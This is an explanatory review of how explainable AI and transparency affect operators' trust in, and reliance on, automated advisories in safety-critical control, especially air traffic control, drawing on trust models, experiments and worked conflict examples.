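# How explainable AI affects human trust in safety-critical automated control systems

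## Operators, automated control and explanations: the basic terms

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that make an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. In aviation, shipping, power generation and medicine, engineers are building AI systems that recommend or take actions while a trained person, called the operator, stays responsible for the result. The operator might be an air traffic controller, a pilot or someone at the controls of a chemical plant. Operators often have little time to decide whether to accept the system's output. An explanation is information about why the system produced that output, and many researchers expect explanations to make operators more willing to use such systems and better at using them.

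### Supervisory control

The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of air traffic control, defines automation as a device or system that does all or part of a job a human operator used to do. Under this definition, a device can stop counting as automation over time. People no longer think of the electric starter motor, which replaced a hand crank, as automation, but they still apply the term to autopilots and cruise control.

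When a machine does the job, the operator sets goals, monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. A pilot who enters an altitude into the autopilot and then watches the climb is a supervisory controller. The argument for keeping a person in this role is that designers cannot foresee every situation, hardware and software will eventually fail, and people are flexible enough to handle what the automation cannot.

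The tasks that automation leaves to operators include watching for rare, unexpected events, which people do badly. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists this among the known weaknesses of controllers. Better automation may make the problem worse. According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. The paper reviews experiments on one proposed remedy, which is to let the operator see what the automation is doing and why.

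### A controller and an advisory

An en-route controller manages aircraft between departure and arrival, usually while they cruise, within a block of airspace called a sector. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes the main task as guiding aircraft from the sector's entry points to its exit points while avoiding conflicts. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will pass too close to each other unless someone acts.

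Two aircraft are legally "too close", or have lost separation, only when they breach both the horizontal and the vertical minimum. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Radar Separation* rules set the en-route horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) below 60,000 feet, and allow 3 in some designated lower airspace. The aviation magazine Flying, in *separation standards*, gives the usual vertical minimum as 1,000 feet.

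Suppose two airliners are cruising at the same height and at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. One is flying east and is 80 nautical miles short of the point where their routes cross. The other is flying north and is 84 short. After t minutes the distance between them, in nautical miles, is

d(t) = √((80 − 8t)² + (84 − 8t)²)

If neither aircraft changes course, the distance between them will be smallest after 10.25 minutes, at about 2.8 nautical miles. This smallest distance is called their closest point of approach, and here it is well under 5 nautical miles.

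Suppose an AI system for conflict detection and resolution finds this pair and shows the controller an advisory, or recommended action: turn the northbound aircraft 5 degrees left. If the pilot turns at once, the northbound aircraft passes behind the other, and the distance between them at the closest point of approach grows to about 7.9 nautical miles. The advisory is correct, but a turn of 10 degrees to the right also works. The northbound aircraft then passes in front, and the closest distance is about 7.3 nautical miles. A climb of 1,000 feet works too, if the aircraft completes it in time.

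Real sectors offer many more options than these. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) notes that designers usually divide headings into steps of 5 degrees, which makes 72 directions, and that an aircraft might also climb or descend to any of about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. The controller may prefer one answer because of, for example, a third aircraft, a storm, or what the controller of the next sector expects. But the screen shows only "5 degrees left", and the controller has other aircraft to look after at the same time.

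Automated help can also take forms other than an advisory, which chooses an action for the controller to approve. In 2024 the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre introduced a display that marks which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. Zou and colleagues describe such tools as showing the controller the limits and leaving the choice open.

### Stages and levels of automation

The controller's task has four stages: gathering information (radar positions, flight plans), analysing it (computing the closest point of approach), deciding (choosing the left turn) and acting (getting the instruction to the pilot). Engineers can automate each stage separately. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation* reports two experiments in simulated approach control, using a simulator that had a mode of control for each stage. Conflict alerts automate the analysis but leave the decision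 to the controller, whereas advisories also automate part of the decision.

Within a stage there is also a question of how much the machine does. The best-known answer is a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which both National Research Council studies reproduce:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all |
| 2 | Offers every possible action |
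| 3 | Offers a short list |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program so determines |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human |

If the controller must read the left turn to the pilot over the radio, the advisory is at level 4. If the controller can send it to the cockpit with one keystroke by data link, a digital text connection, the advisory is close to level 5. At level 6, the system carries out the same advice unless the controller stops it. At level 7 and above, an explanation arrives too late to affect the action it explains, though it may still help the controller decide when to take over.

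The numbers assigned to levels of automation are labels, and the National Research Council warns against treating them as measurements. It proposes setting the level according to risk, with less automation when the consequences of a decision are less certain. For example, handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable results, but the results of instructing a pilot are unpredictable because the pilot may be unable to comply or may make a mistake.

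Experimenters tend to use a coarser division, and regulators have their own classes of AI. Van de Merwe and colleagues found three arrangements in the 17 experiments they reviewed, in which operators respond to a system's proposals, supervise a system that acts, or only monitor it. An explanation serves a different purpose in each. It can help an operator choose or notice when to intervene, but success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second.

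### Trust, reliance and their failures

Whether the controller accepts the left turn depends partly on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or another person. Uncertainty is essential to the definition because a controller who could check every advisory completely, without losing time, would have little use for trust.

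Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step, as when a controller trusts the system but ignores its advisory because reading it takes longer than solving the problem by hand. A controller may also follow a system they doubt because six other aircraft need attention. Workload and confidence in one's own skill both affect reliance without first changing trust.

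Researchers differ on how to separate trust from reliance. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, a study of brain activity in people working with an AI agent, use a definition of trust as willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to behaviour than Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude. They also note that researchers measure trust through surveys and by whether people accept a recommendation. In Lee and See's terms, accepting a recommendation is evidence of reliance, so an experiment may raise acceptance without changing trust.

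Lee and See name three kinds of information on which trust is based. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has done it so far. For example, the controller has seen a few hundred advisories, and nearly all of them kept the aircraft apart. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Here it would matter whether the system accounts for wind. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A system meant for aircraft in level cruise may do badly with a stream of climbing departures.

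Most explanations supply information about process. People can come to trust a system for its good record without any explanation, but Lee and See argue that trust with only one basis is fragile. A controller who knows only the system's record cannot tell whether unusual traffic resembles the cases the system handled well.

Trust in a system can be too high as well as too low. It is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the system gets much worse and the operator's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. An air traffic controller whose trust is highly specific might trust the system's conflict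 detection but doubt its choice of turns, and doubt both in a thunderstorm. An average score on a trust questionnaire may not show these differences.

Poorly calibrated trust can lead operators to rely on automation too much or too little. The standard terms for these failures, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation.

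Parasuraman and Riley trace a good deal of disuse to false alarms, which designers can cause by forgetting how rare the dangerous event is. Imagine a conflict alert that catches 99% of real conflicts and goes off wrongly for 1% of harmless pairs. If 10 pairs in every 10,000 are in conflict, the alert catches about 10 of them and also sounds for about 100 harmless pairs. Only one alert in eleven is real. An operator who starts to ignore this alert is responding to its actual record, and a course on the value of automation will not fix that. (Parasuraman and Riley have a third term, abuse, for automating a function without due regard for what happens to the operator's performance. Here the fault lies with designers and managers.)

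### Interpretable models and added explanations

There are two ways to give the controller a reason for the left turn. The first is to build the system so that people can follow its reasoning. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. The route planner of Zou and colleagues is interpretable by design. At each step it works out which points the aircraft can reach without a conflict, and it records the candidate routes in a search tree that a person can trace branch by branch. Its fastest version took 3.2 milliseconds on average to find a path in a Dutch sector.

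Agent Mallard, a program by Kent and colleagues, picks from a library of standard manoeuvres that reflects how expert air traffic controllers reason. Before it issues an instruction, it is designed to simulate the result under changes in wind, slow pilot responses and loss of radio contact. Each instruction stays linked to the condition that triggered it, so a controller can look up why the program issued it and why at that moment.

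The other way is to add an explanation to a model that nobody can read. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error in simulation, usually produces such models because what the program learns is stored as a large set of numerical weights. Zou and colleagues cite an attempt to explain one by splitting the reward, the score that the program learns to maximise, into meaningful components. A controller could then see, for example, that separation counted for more than delay in the choice of the left turn. The network that produced those numbers would still be as hard to read as before. Other methods fit a simpler account to a finished model, and that account can be wrong about the model even when the advisory is right. This problem hardly arises with a search tree, because the tree is itself the reasoning behind the advisory.

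A model can be interpretable without the operator understanding it. Zou and colleagues separate the interpretability of their algorithm from what controllers would understand, which only tests with people can establish. Understanding also depends on transparency, which is how much of a system's information, reasoning and expected results its display shows the operator. A planner with a fully traceable search tree has almost no transparency if the screen shows only "5 degrees left".

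### From explanation to adoption

The usual argument for explainable AI in control rooms is that operators do not trust systems they cannot understand and do not use systems they do not trust, so explanations will raise trust, and trust will lead to adoption. Zou and colleagues write that the "black-box" nature of learned models may hinder acceptance and trust among controllers. Kent and colleagues report the common criticism that opacity holds back both trust and practical deployment. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) concludes that making the behaviour of AI agents transparent to controllers will be essential.

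None of the three tested whether it is true. Zou and colleagues ran no user study, and Kent and colleagues had done only preliminary walkthroughs with British controllers. Procter and Rouncefield watched and interviewed controllers in two British operations rooms, but the tools there were existing ones, such as conflict detection. Explanation plays a modest role in their observations. Controllers knew something about how their tools worked, but they also compared one tool with another and had learned from experience and colleagues which unusual cases needed a second look. They had been trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

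Each step of the argument can fail. An explanation may not produce understanding. Operators may not rely on automation they trust, and Lee and See give workload and time as reasons. Adoption depends on certification as well as on what controllers think. Understanding may also lower trust. Lee and See expect operators to trust algorithms that they can understand and that seem capable of doing the job. If an explanation reveals that the left turn takes no account of a storm, the controller ought to trust that advisory less and reject it. An experimenter who measured only trust scores and the number of advisories accepted would record this as a failure of the explanation.

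## How operators come to trust a system and act on that trust

A controller who rejects an advised left turn because of a storm will judge the next advisory differently. Trust grows or declines over hundreds of such decisions, and each decision also affects what the operator later sees of the system. Lee and See therefore depict trust and reliance as a loop.

### The loop from observation to reliance

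Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, wrote the loop as a set of equations. It starts when the operator observes the system and updates a belief about how capable it is. In the model, each observation moves the belief part of the way towards the system's true capability, and the size of the step depends on how much the display reveals. Trust then follows the belief with a lag:

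T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + ε(n)

Here T(n) is trust after the nth observation, B(n) is the current belief, and ε(n) is random variation. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust adjusts to belief. A matching equation links the operator's self-confidence, meaning confidence in doing the task by hand, to their belief about their own skill.

The operator then compares trust in the system with self-confidence. When trust exceeds self-confidence, a preference for automatic control builds up, and the operator switches to automatic once that preference passes a threshold. Switching to manual requires a preference for manual control to pass a separate threshold. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode, so a small change in trust may not alter behaviour.

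That choice affects what the operator can learn next. Gao and Lee point out that air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they do not accept its information, but nobody can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter without using it. In the model, when an operator has no information about a system, the operator's belief about it drifts back to its starting point. An operator who starts sceptical and switches the system off may therefore never find out that it works well. An advisory falls between these two cases. The controller who turns the northbound aircraft right has seen what the system proposed, but will not see how the left turn would have worked out.

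Operators also learn about systems from other people. Lee and See describe an experiment in which a warning system's false alarms had made people slower to respond, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate cancelled the effect. Lee and See also doubt that people come to trust a system mainly by weighing evidence. They think people judge a system partly by the category it seems to belong to, and that emotion, such as the unease that follows a surprise, plays the largest role.

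### The pasteurisation plant

Much of the early evidence on how trust changes comes from one simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, which John Lee and Neville Moray used in experiments in the early 1990s. Participants ran the semi-automatic plant and could leave its controllers on automatic or operate them by hand. In the 1992 experiment, each participant worked through 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana et al., 2023, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*).

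The ratings depended on the plant's performance, measured as total output divided by total input, and on whether a fault had occurred. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments on the plant. Lee found that both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. Trust fell when a fault occurred and took time to recover after the plant was working again.

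A model that uses only the current trial cannot reproduce this slow recovery, so Lee and Moray used a time-series model, in which earlier trials count too:

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t − 1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t − 1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust in trial t, P(t) is performance, and F(t) indicates whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. The three φ terms set how much of the previous trial's trust, performance and faults carries over, and a(t) is random noise.

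Suppose, for illustration, that performance stays constant, φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero, and a fault takes 2 points off trust in each trial where it occurs. If the fault lasts one trial, trust is 2 points below normal in that trial, then 1.2, then about 0.7, then about 0.4. If the fault continues, it takes off another 2 points in each trial before trust has fully recovered, so trust is 2 points below normal, then 3.2, then about 3.9, and eventually levels off at 5 points below.

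Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why these influences should add up, and that it applies only where someone can measure performance and faults. The second limitation is a problem in air traffic control because a sector has no obvious equivalent of output divided by input, and nearly all aircraft stay safely apart whoever chooses the headings.

The fault term means that a fault can lower trust by more than its effect on output would justify. Muir and Moray, who also used a simulated pasteurisation plant, found in 1996 that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, including errors that had no effect on what the plant produced. A controller might likewise lose trust in a system that keeps proposing odd but safe turns.

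Some findings from these experiments have not held up. Muir and Moray found that trust rested first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability, and only later on its predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), a different Lee, with Yamani and colleagues, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability best predicted overall trust. Their participants also used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's had.

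### Trust against self-confidence

The second experiment in Lee's dissertation compared trust with self-confidence. Operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and to take manual control when they trusted themselves more. A time-series model that combined the two ratings with each operator's bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. Lee and Moray published the same figures in 1994. A third experiment, with different faults, gave similar results.

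The gap between operators' trust in automation and their confidence in themselves predicts whether they will use the automation more accurately than trust alone, because they are choosing between the automation and doing the job by hand. Suppose one operator rates trust at 8 and self-confidence at 9, and another rates them at 5 and 3. The first will probably work by hand and the second will probably use the automation, even though the first trusts it more.

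This may help to explain why studies have found a weak and inconsistent link between people's trust in automation and their use of it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between how much people said they trusted automation and how much they used it or followed its advice. The weighted average was 0.15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. For the 18 people in Lee and Moray's 1992 study, the correlations were slightly negative, between −0.17 and −0.23. Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation, but Patton's table lists two figures for their six participants, 0.71 and −0.16.

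Lee's percentages and Patton's average measure different things. Patton compared people with one another, while Lee followed operators from trial to trial, using a model that also included self-confidence and how much each person liked automation. Those personal biases account for some of the 60.9% to 86.5%, so the total is a poor guide to how much use would change if a designer raised trust.

Patton also ran three new experiments. In a warehouse task, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the task harder had no effect on use, but it had not changed their self-confidence either. In the second experiment, people detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, use depended on how heavy the workload felt and on changes in the gap between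 trust and self-confidence.

Operators are more willing to switch from automatic to manual control than the reverse. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual when the automation was at fault. When a disturbance interfered with manual control of the plant, very few switched to automatic, and some stayed in manual until the plant failed catastrophically.

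Experienced controllers have good reason to be confident in their own skill, which limits how much an explanation can change their behaviour by raising their trust. If an explanation raises a controller's trust from 6 to 7 while self-confidence stays at 9, the model predicts no change in behaviour. The same increase in trust might lead a trainee with a self-confidence of 6 to start following the advisories. The explanation could therefore seem effective when tested with students but useless when tested with experts.

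### Learning where a tool is weak

People in these experiments used the automation for a few days at most, whereas controllers use their tools for years, alongside colleagues who also use them. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, draw on their visits to the British operations rooms, simulator training sessions, and discussions of about an hour each with 12 controllers.

One controller described a tool that would list many potential conflicts for an aircraft the controller wanted to climb. At least half were never conflicts, and the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another put the tool's success rate at about 90% and had learned where to be careful: "I've been caught out here before." Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours", by analogy with a map, for this knowledge of which situations call for more or less trust in a tool. In Lee and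 See's terms, the controller's trust has high specificity.

These controllers kept using the tool despite its false alarms and decided for themselves which alerts to act on, although Parasuraman and Riley's account of disuse might suggest they would abandon it. How well they chose is uncertain because the evidence is their own description. A controller who dismissed a real alert might never learn of the mistake if no harm followed, perhaps because the aircraft turned for some other reason.

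Controllers also learn a system's strengths and limits from one another. Members of a watch, a group that works the same shift pattern, copy each other's shortcuts and discuss why they work. Different watches end up using the same equipment differently. Knowing how a tool works also helps controllers decide when to cross-check it. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield note that conflict detection in upper airspace relies on the clearances controllers have issued. A controller who knows this has a reason to check the radar when an aircraft may not be flying as cleared.

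Controllers also trust some colleagues more than others. A controller leaves more unsaid when agreeing with a familiar, experienced colleague how an aircraft will pass between their sectors, and takes shortcuts that save time and fuel. The same controller spells things out and works more formally with a newcomer. Controllers can work with newcomers at all because they trust the institution. Every controller must qualify on the particular sector and, in Britain, must then control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, which also protects against loss of skill.

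A new AI system would have no history of shared shifts, and no one has yet settled what its equivalent of qualifying on a sector would be. People may also delegate to machines and colleagues for different reasons. Lee and See describe another pasteurisation experiment in which participants could hand over control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants thought the partner was a machine, possibly because people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but keep all of it when they delegate to a machine.

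Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool need not be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can learn where it goes wrong. They want explanations to help controllers learn this by linking the system's behaviour to the circumstances that produce it. This purpose differs from persuading a controller to accept the advisory on the screen. The approach assumes that the system does not change. If developers retrain it every few months, it may start to fail in different cases, and what controllers have learned about the old version may mislead them about the new one.

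### Measuring trust

Patton cites a review that found more than 30 ways of measuring trust. Most fall into three groups: asking people, watching what they do and recording signals from the body.

Researchers can measure trust by asking people to rate it from 1 to 10, as Lee and Moray did. The most cited instrument is a longer questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that used questionnaires with several items in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and found that the definitions of trust and the questions varied widely. They distinguish cognitive trust, a judgement that the system is competent and reliable, from affective trust, a feeling of security. They expect affective trust to matter more with humanlike systems such as chatbots, and cognitive trust to matter more where safety is at stake. If they are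 right, a questionnaire written for chatbots may measure the wrong kind of trust in a control room.

Behavioural measures include how often people switch the automation on, accept its recommendations or check the data behind them. For alarms, Patton distinguishes between acting when the alarm sounds and carrying on when it is silent. False alarms make people less likely to act when the alarm sounds, while missed events make them less likely to carry on when it is silent, so one overall score can hide which behaviour has changed. Checking tends to fall as trust rises. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Across the eye-movement studies that Patton collected, the average correlation between trust and monitoring was −0.31, stronger than the link between trust and use.

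Physiological measures, such as heart rate, sweating, eye movements and brain activity, can track an operator continuously without interrupting the work. Eloy and colleagues fitted 38 students with caps that use infrared light to detect changes in blood oxygen in the brain. The students worked in pairs with an AI agent, using past crime data to decide where to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. Signals from the 15 seconds before a decision could be used to predict whether a person would trust the agent. But the study used the decision itself as the measure of trust, so the signals predicted behaviour and cannot show whether someone accepted advice out of trust or for some other reason.

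The three kinds of measure can disagree even when none is faulty. During a traffic peak, a controller may accept six advisories in a row for lack of time, show signs of heavy mental effort, and rate the system 4 out of 10 once traffic eases.

None of these measures shows whether the operator was right to trust the system. To find that out, an experimenter has to know which advice was correct.

### Accepting good advice and refusing bad advice

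Suppose an operator makes a decision alone, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. Relative AI reliance is how often the operator switches to the AI's answer when the first decision was wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often the operator keeps the first decision when it was right and the AI is wrong. An operator who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 100% on both measures.

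Take 30 cases, 20 of the first kind and 10 of the second, and compare what operators do without and with explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: operator switches | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| AI wrong: operator holds | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 20% |
| Correct final decisions | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
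| Good advice refused | 5 | 2 |
| Bad advice accepted | 6 | 8 |

With explanations, accuracy improved slightly and acceptance rose from 21 cases to 26, but the operators became worse at telling good advice from bad. Their acceptance of good advice rose from 75% to 90%, while their acceptance of bad advice rose from 60% to 80%, so the gap between the two narrowed from 15 percentage points to 10. The explanations made them more willing to agree with the AI in general. In the 10 cases where the AI was wrong, this looks like automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other information.

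Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each type of error does. Let r be the harm from each refusal of good advice and a the harm from each acceptance of bad advice. The total harm is 5r + 6a without explanations and 2r + 8a with them. The explanations remove 3r and add 2a, so they help only if a is less than 1.5 times r.

In air traffic control, the ratio of a, the harm from accepting a bad advisory, to r, the harm from refusing a good one, depends on how the advisories are used. If they are shortcuts, refusing a good one adds a minute or two of flying time, while accepting a bad one may bring two aircraft too close together. Then a is far larger than 1.5r, and the explanations have made things worse. If the operator is first deciding whether two aircraft are in conflict, and either error means missing a real conflict, a and r are about equal and the explanations have helped.

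The mix of cases also matters. If the AI alone were right in 100 cases for every one in which the operator alone was right, and operators' rates stayed the same, the explanations would help as long as a was less than 75 times r. But those rates would probably change, because operators who rarely see an error become less likely to notice one.

These measures are harder to use in an operations room than in a laboratory because they compare the operator's final decision with one made before the advice appeared. A controller may see "5 degrees left" before looking at the two aircraft, and so have no first decision to compare. Experimenters can require people to decide first, but that makes them think about the problem before they see the AI's answer, which a busy controller might not do.

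## What an explanation shows an operator and how it is made

To explain an advisory, a program first computes something about the advisory or the model that produced it, and a display then shows the operator the result as a picture, a number or a sentence. The computation may misdescribe the model, and the display may leave out what the operator needs.

A conflict with round numbers makes both steps easier to follow. Aircraft A is at (0, 0) and flies east. Aircraft B is at (40, −40), which is 40 nautical miles east and 40 south of A, and flies north at the same height. Each covers 8 nautical miles a minute. Let r be B's position relative to A, and w be B's velocity relative to A. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, they will be closest after

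t = −(r·w)/|w|²

minutes, at a distance of

d = |r + wt|

Here r is (40, −40) and w is (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8). That makes r·w equal to −640 and |w|² equal to 128, so t is 5 and d is 0. The two aircraft will meet in five minutes. (A negative t would mean that they had already passed their closest point and were moving apart.)

If A turns right by 10 degrees, w becomes (−7.88, 9.39) and d is 4.9 nautical miles, under the minimum of 5. A right turn of 15 degrees increases d to 7.4 nautical miles and takes A behind B. Suppose a system advises the 15-degree turn, which puts A on a compass heading of 105 degrees instead of 090.

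### What a program can compute about an advisory

| Explanation | What the program computes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How strongly each input affects the output | What did the output depend on? |
| Counterfactual | A change to the situation that would change the output | What would have to be different? |
| Similar past cases | The stored situations nearest to this one | What happened when traffic looked like this? |
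| Stated confidence | The probability that an output or prediction is right | How likely is an error? |
| Displayed plan | The instructions due to follow this one | What comes next, and for which aircraft? |

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) applied feature attribution to a very simple case in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*. They trained a small neural network to steer one aircraft across a square 40 nautical miles wide, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the aircraft can turn 5 degrees left or right, or hold its heading. The network scores each option by predicting the future reward, and the aircraft takes the option with the highest score.

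The network's six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. To explain a step, a program calculates the gradient of the highest score, which is how much that score would change if each input changed slightly. A bar chart then shows the relative size of the six results. The bars for the zone were tallest as the aircraft passed close to it, and the bar for distance from the target became tallest on the final stretch.

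Attribution can also score whole aircraft. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) describes a model trained on surveillance data from around Incheon airport in South Korea. Its attention scores, which are weights inside the model, are used to measure how much each aircraft influences the traffic as a whole. In the crossing example, B would presumably get a high score and a distant aircraft a low one. But the controller could not tell from B's high score whether B was a reason to turn right or left.

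A counterfactual explanation is more specific. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns AI agents in a simulated copy of British airspace, gives the example of an agent that turns one aircraft right to keep it away from another. The agent would have issued no instruction if the other aircraft had been 10 flight levels higher. Ten flight levels are 1,000 feet, the minimum vertical separation, so the controller can see which rule was involved. A program can find counterfactuals by altering the inputs and rerunning the model until the output changes.

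Many counterfactuals are usually true at once. In the crossing example, no turn would be needed if B were 1,000 feet higher, or if it were 7.1 nautical miles further south. The designer has to choose which one to show, and neither helps much if the controller cannot move B.

A counterfactual about the controller's own choices may be more useful. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) includes one in a display for a conflict-solving program. Its "limit" solution shows what the controller will have to do if nobody carries out the advice right away. In the crossing example, aircraft A needs a turn of just over 10 degrees now, but just over 20 if the controller waits two and a half minutes.

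To find similar past cases, a program needs a store of cases and a measure of similarity, such as the difference in crossing angle, speed and time until the aircraft are closest. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues trained one version of a neural network on 720 recorded solutions by air traffic controllers and another on 1,296. A display could use such records to show how controllers handled similar crossings. The match might still be misleading, because two crossings with identical geometry may need different turns if there is a storm beside one of them.

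When a system states its confidence as a probability, the controller has to know what the probability refers to. A network trained on controllers' choices might give 80% to a right turn of 11 to 15 degrees. That would be the chance that a controller would choose such a turn, which differs from the chance that the aircraft will stay apart. Tuor's *Designing Explanations for AI-driven Trajectory Predictions* describes a prototype that shows predictions of where aircraft will be, drawn as fields of probability at successive times. Both kinds of probability need checking against experience. About nine in ten of the predictions marked 90% should come true.

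Displayed plans show how one instruction fits with the next. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes their use with an experimental agent called Falcon. Falcon looks for the most efficient plan for an aircraft entering the sector. It identifies the aircraft that constrain that plan, then the aircraft that constrain those, and optimises the plans of the whole group together. The display draws the plans as lines and circles the relevant aircraft.

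A simpler agent, Hawk, follows rules and doesn't look beyond its next instruction, so it has no plan to display. Controllers could only infer from its past instructions whether it behaved as if it had a plan. They could still learn from which aircraft it marked as relevant. For example, it marked one aircraft because a faster one was catching up with it, and the controllers thought this was overcautious because the speed difference was only 12 knots.

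Some records suit training better than live work. Kent and colleagues built a timeline for their program, Mallard. The timeline links each conflict to its type, the strategy Mallard chose and the resulting changes of plan. Instructors and controllers can replay it after an exercise to judge whether Mallard's choices match expert practice.

### Levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts explanations into three levels by what they tell the operator. The levels follow Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the crossing example.

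| Level | What the display shows | In the crossing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and proposed action | Turn A right to heading 105 |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considers | A and B will meet in 5 minutes; this turn takes A behind B |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | They pass at 7.4 nautical miles, or 5.9 if the pilot turns a minute late |

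Uncertainty matters here because a pilot who turns two minutes late will pass only 4.4 nautical miles from B. A controller who sees just the 7.4 figure has no warning of this.

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but the levels of transparency are independent. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Showing more gives the operator more to read and is likely to increase workload. They also do not expect trust to rise with transparency if the system is unreliable.

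*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) applies the levels to a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers. Icons show its goal and remaining resources (level 1), the main reason for its current action, such as saving time (level 2), and its predicted arrival and use of resources (level 3). Halos around some icons show uncertainty. According to the paper, showing constraints is useful because an operator may know that one no longer matters and tell the system to ignore it. For example, an air traffic controller might notice that an advised route avoids a military zone that has just opened to civil traffic.

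### The solution space diagram

The solution space diagram shows the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. Borst, Visser and colleagues, in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices*, explain how to construct it. In the crossing example, the first step is to draw a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around B. Two lines from A that just touch the circle form a wedge. If A's velocity relative to B points into the wedge, A will enter the circle. B is 56.6 nautical miles from A, so each line is 5.1 degrees from the direct line between the aircraft.

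The controller, however, gives A a heading and speed over the ground, not relative to B. The next step is therefore to add B's velocity, which moves the whole wedge north by 8 nautical miles a minute on a plot of A's possible velocities. The last step is to lay the wedge over a ring that contains every velocity A can fly. The direction from the centre of the ring gives the heading and the distance gives the speed, so the inner edge is A's slowest speed and the outer edge its fastest. An arrow from the centre marks A's present velocity. If the tip is inside the wedge, A is in conflict with B, and the controller has to change A's heading or speed to move the tip out.

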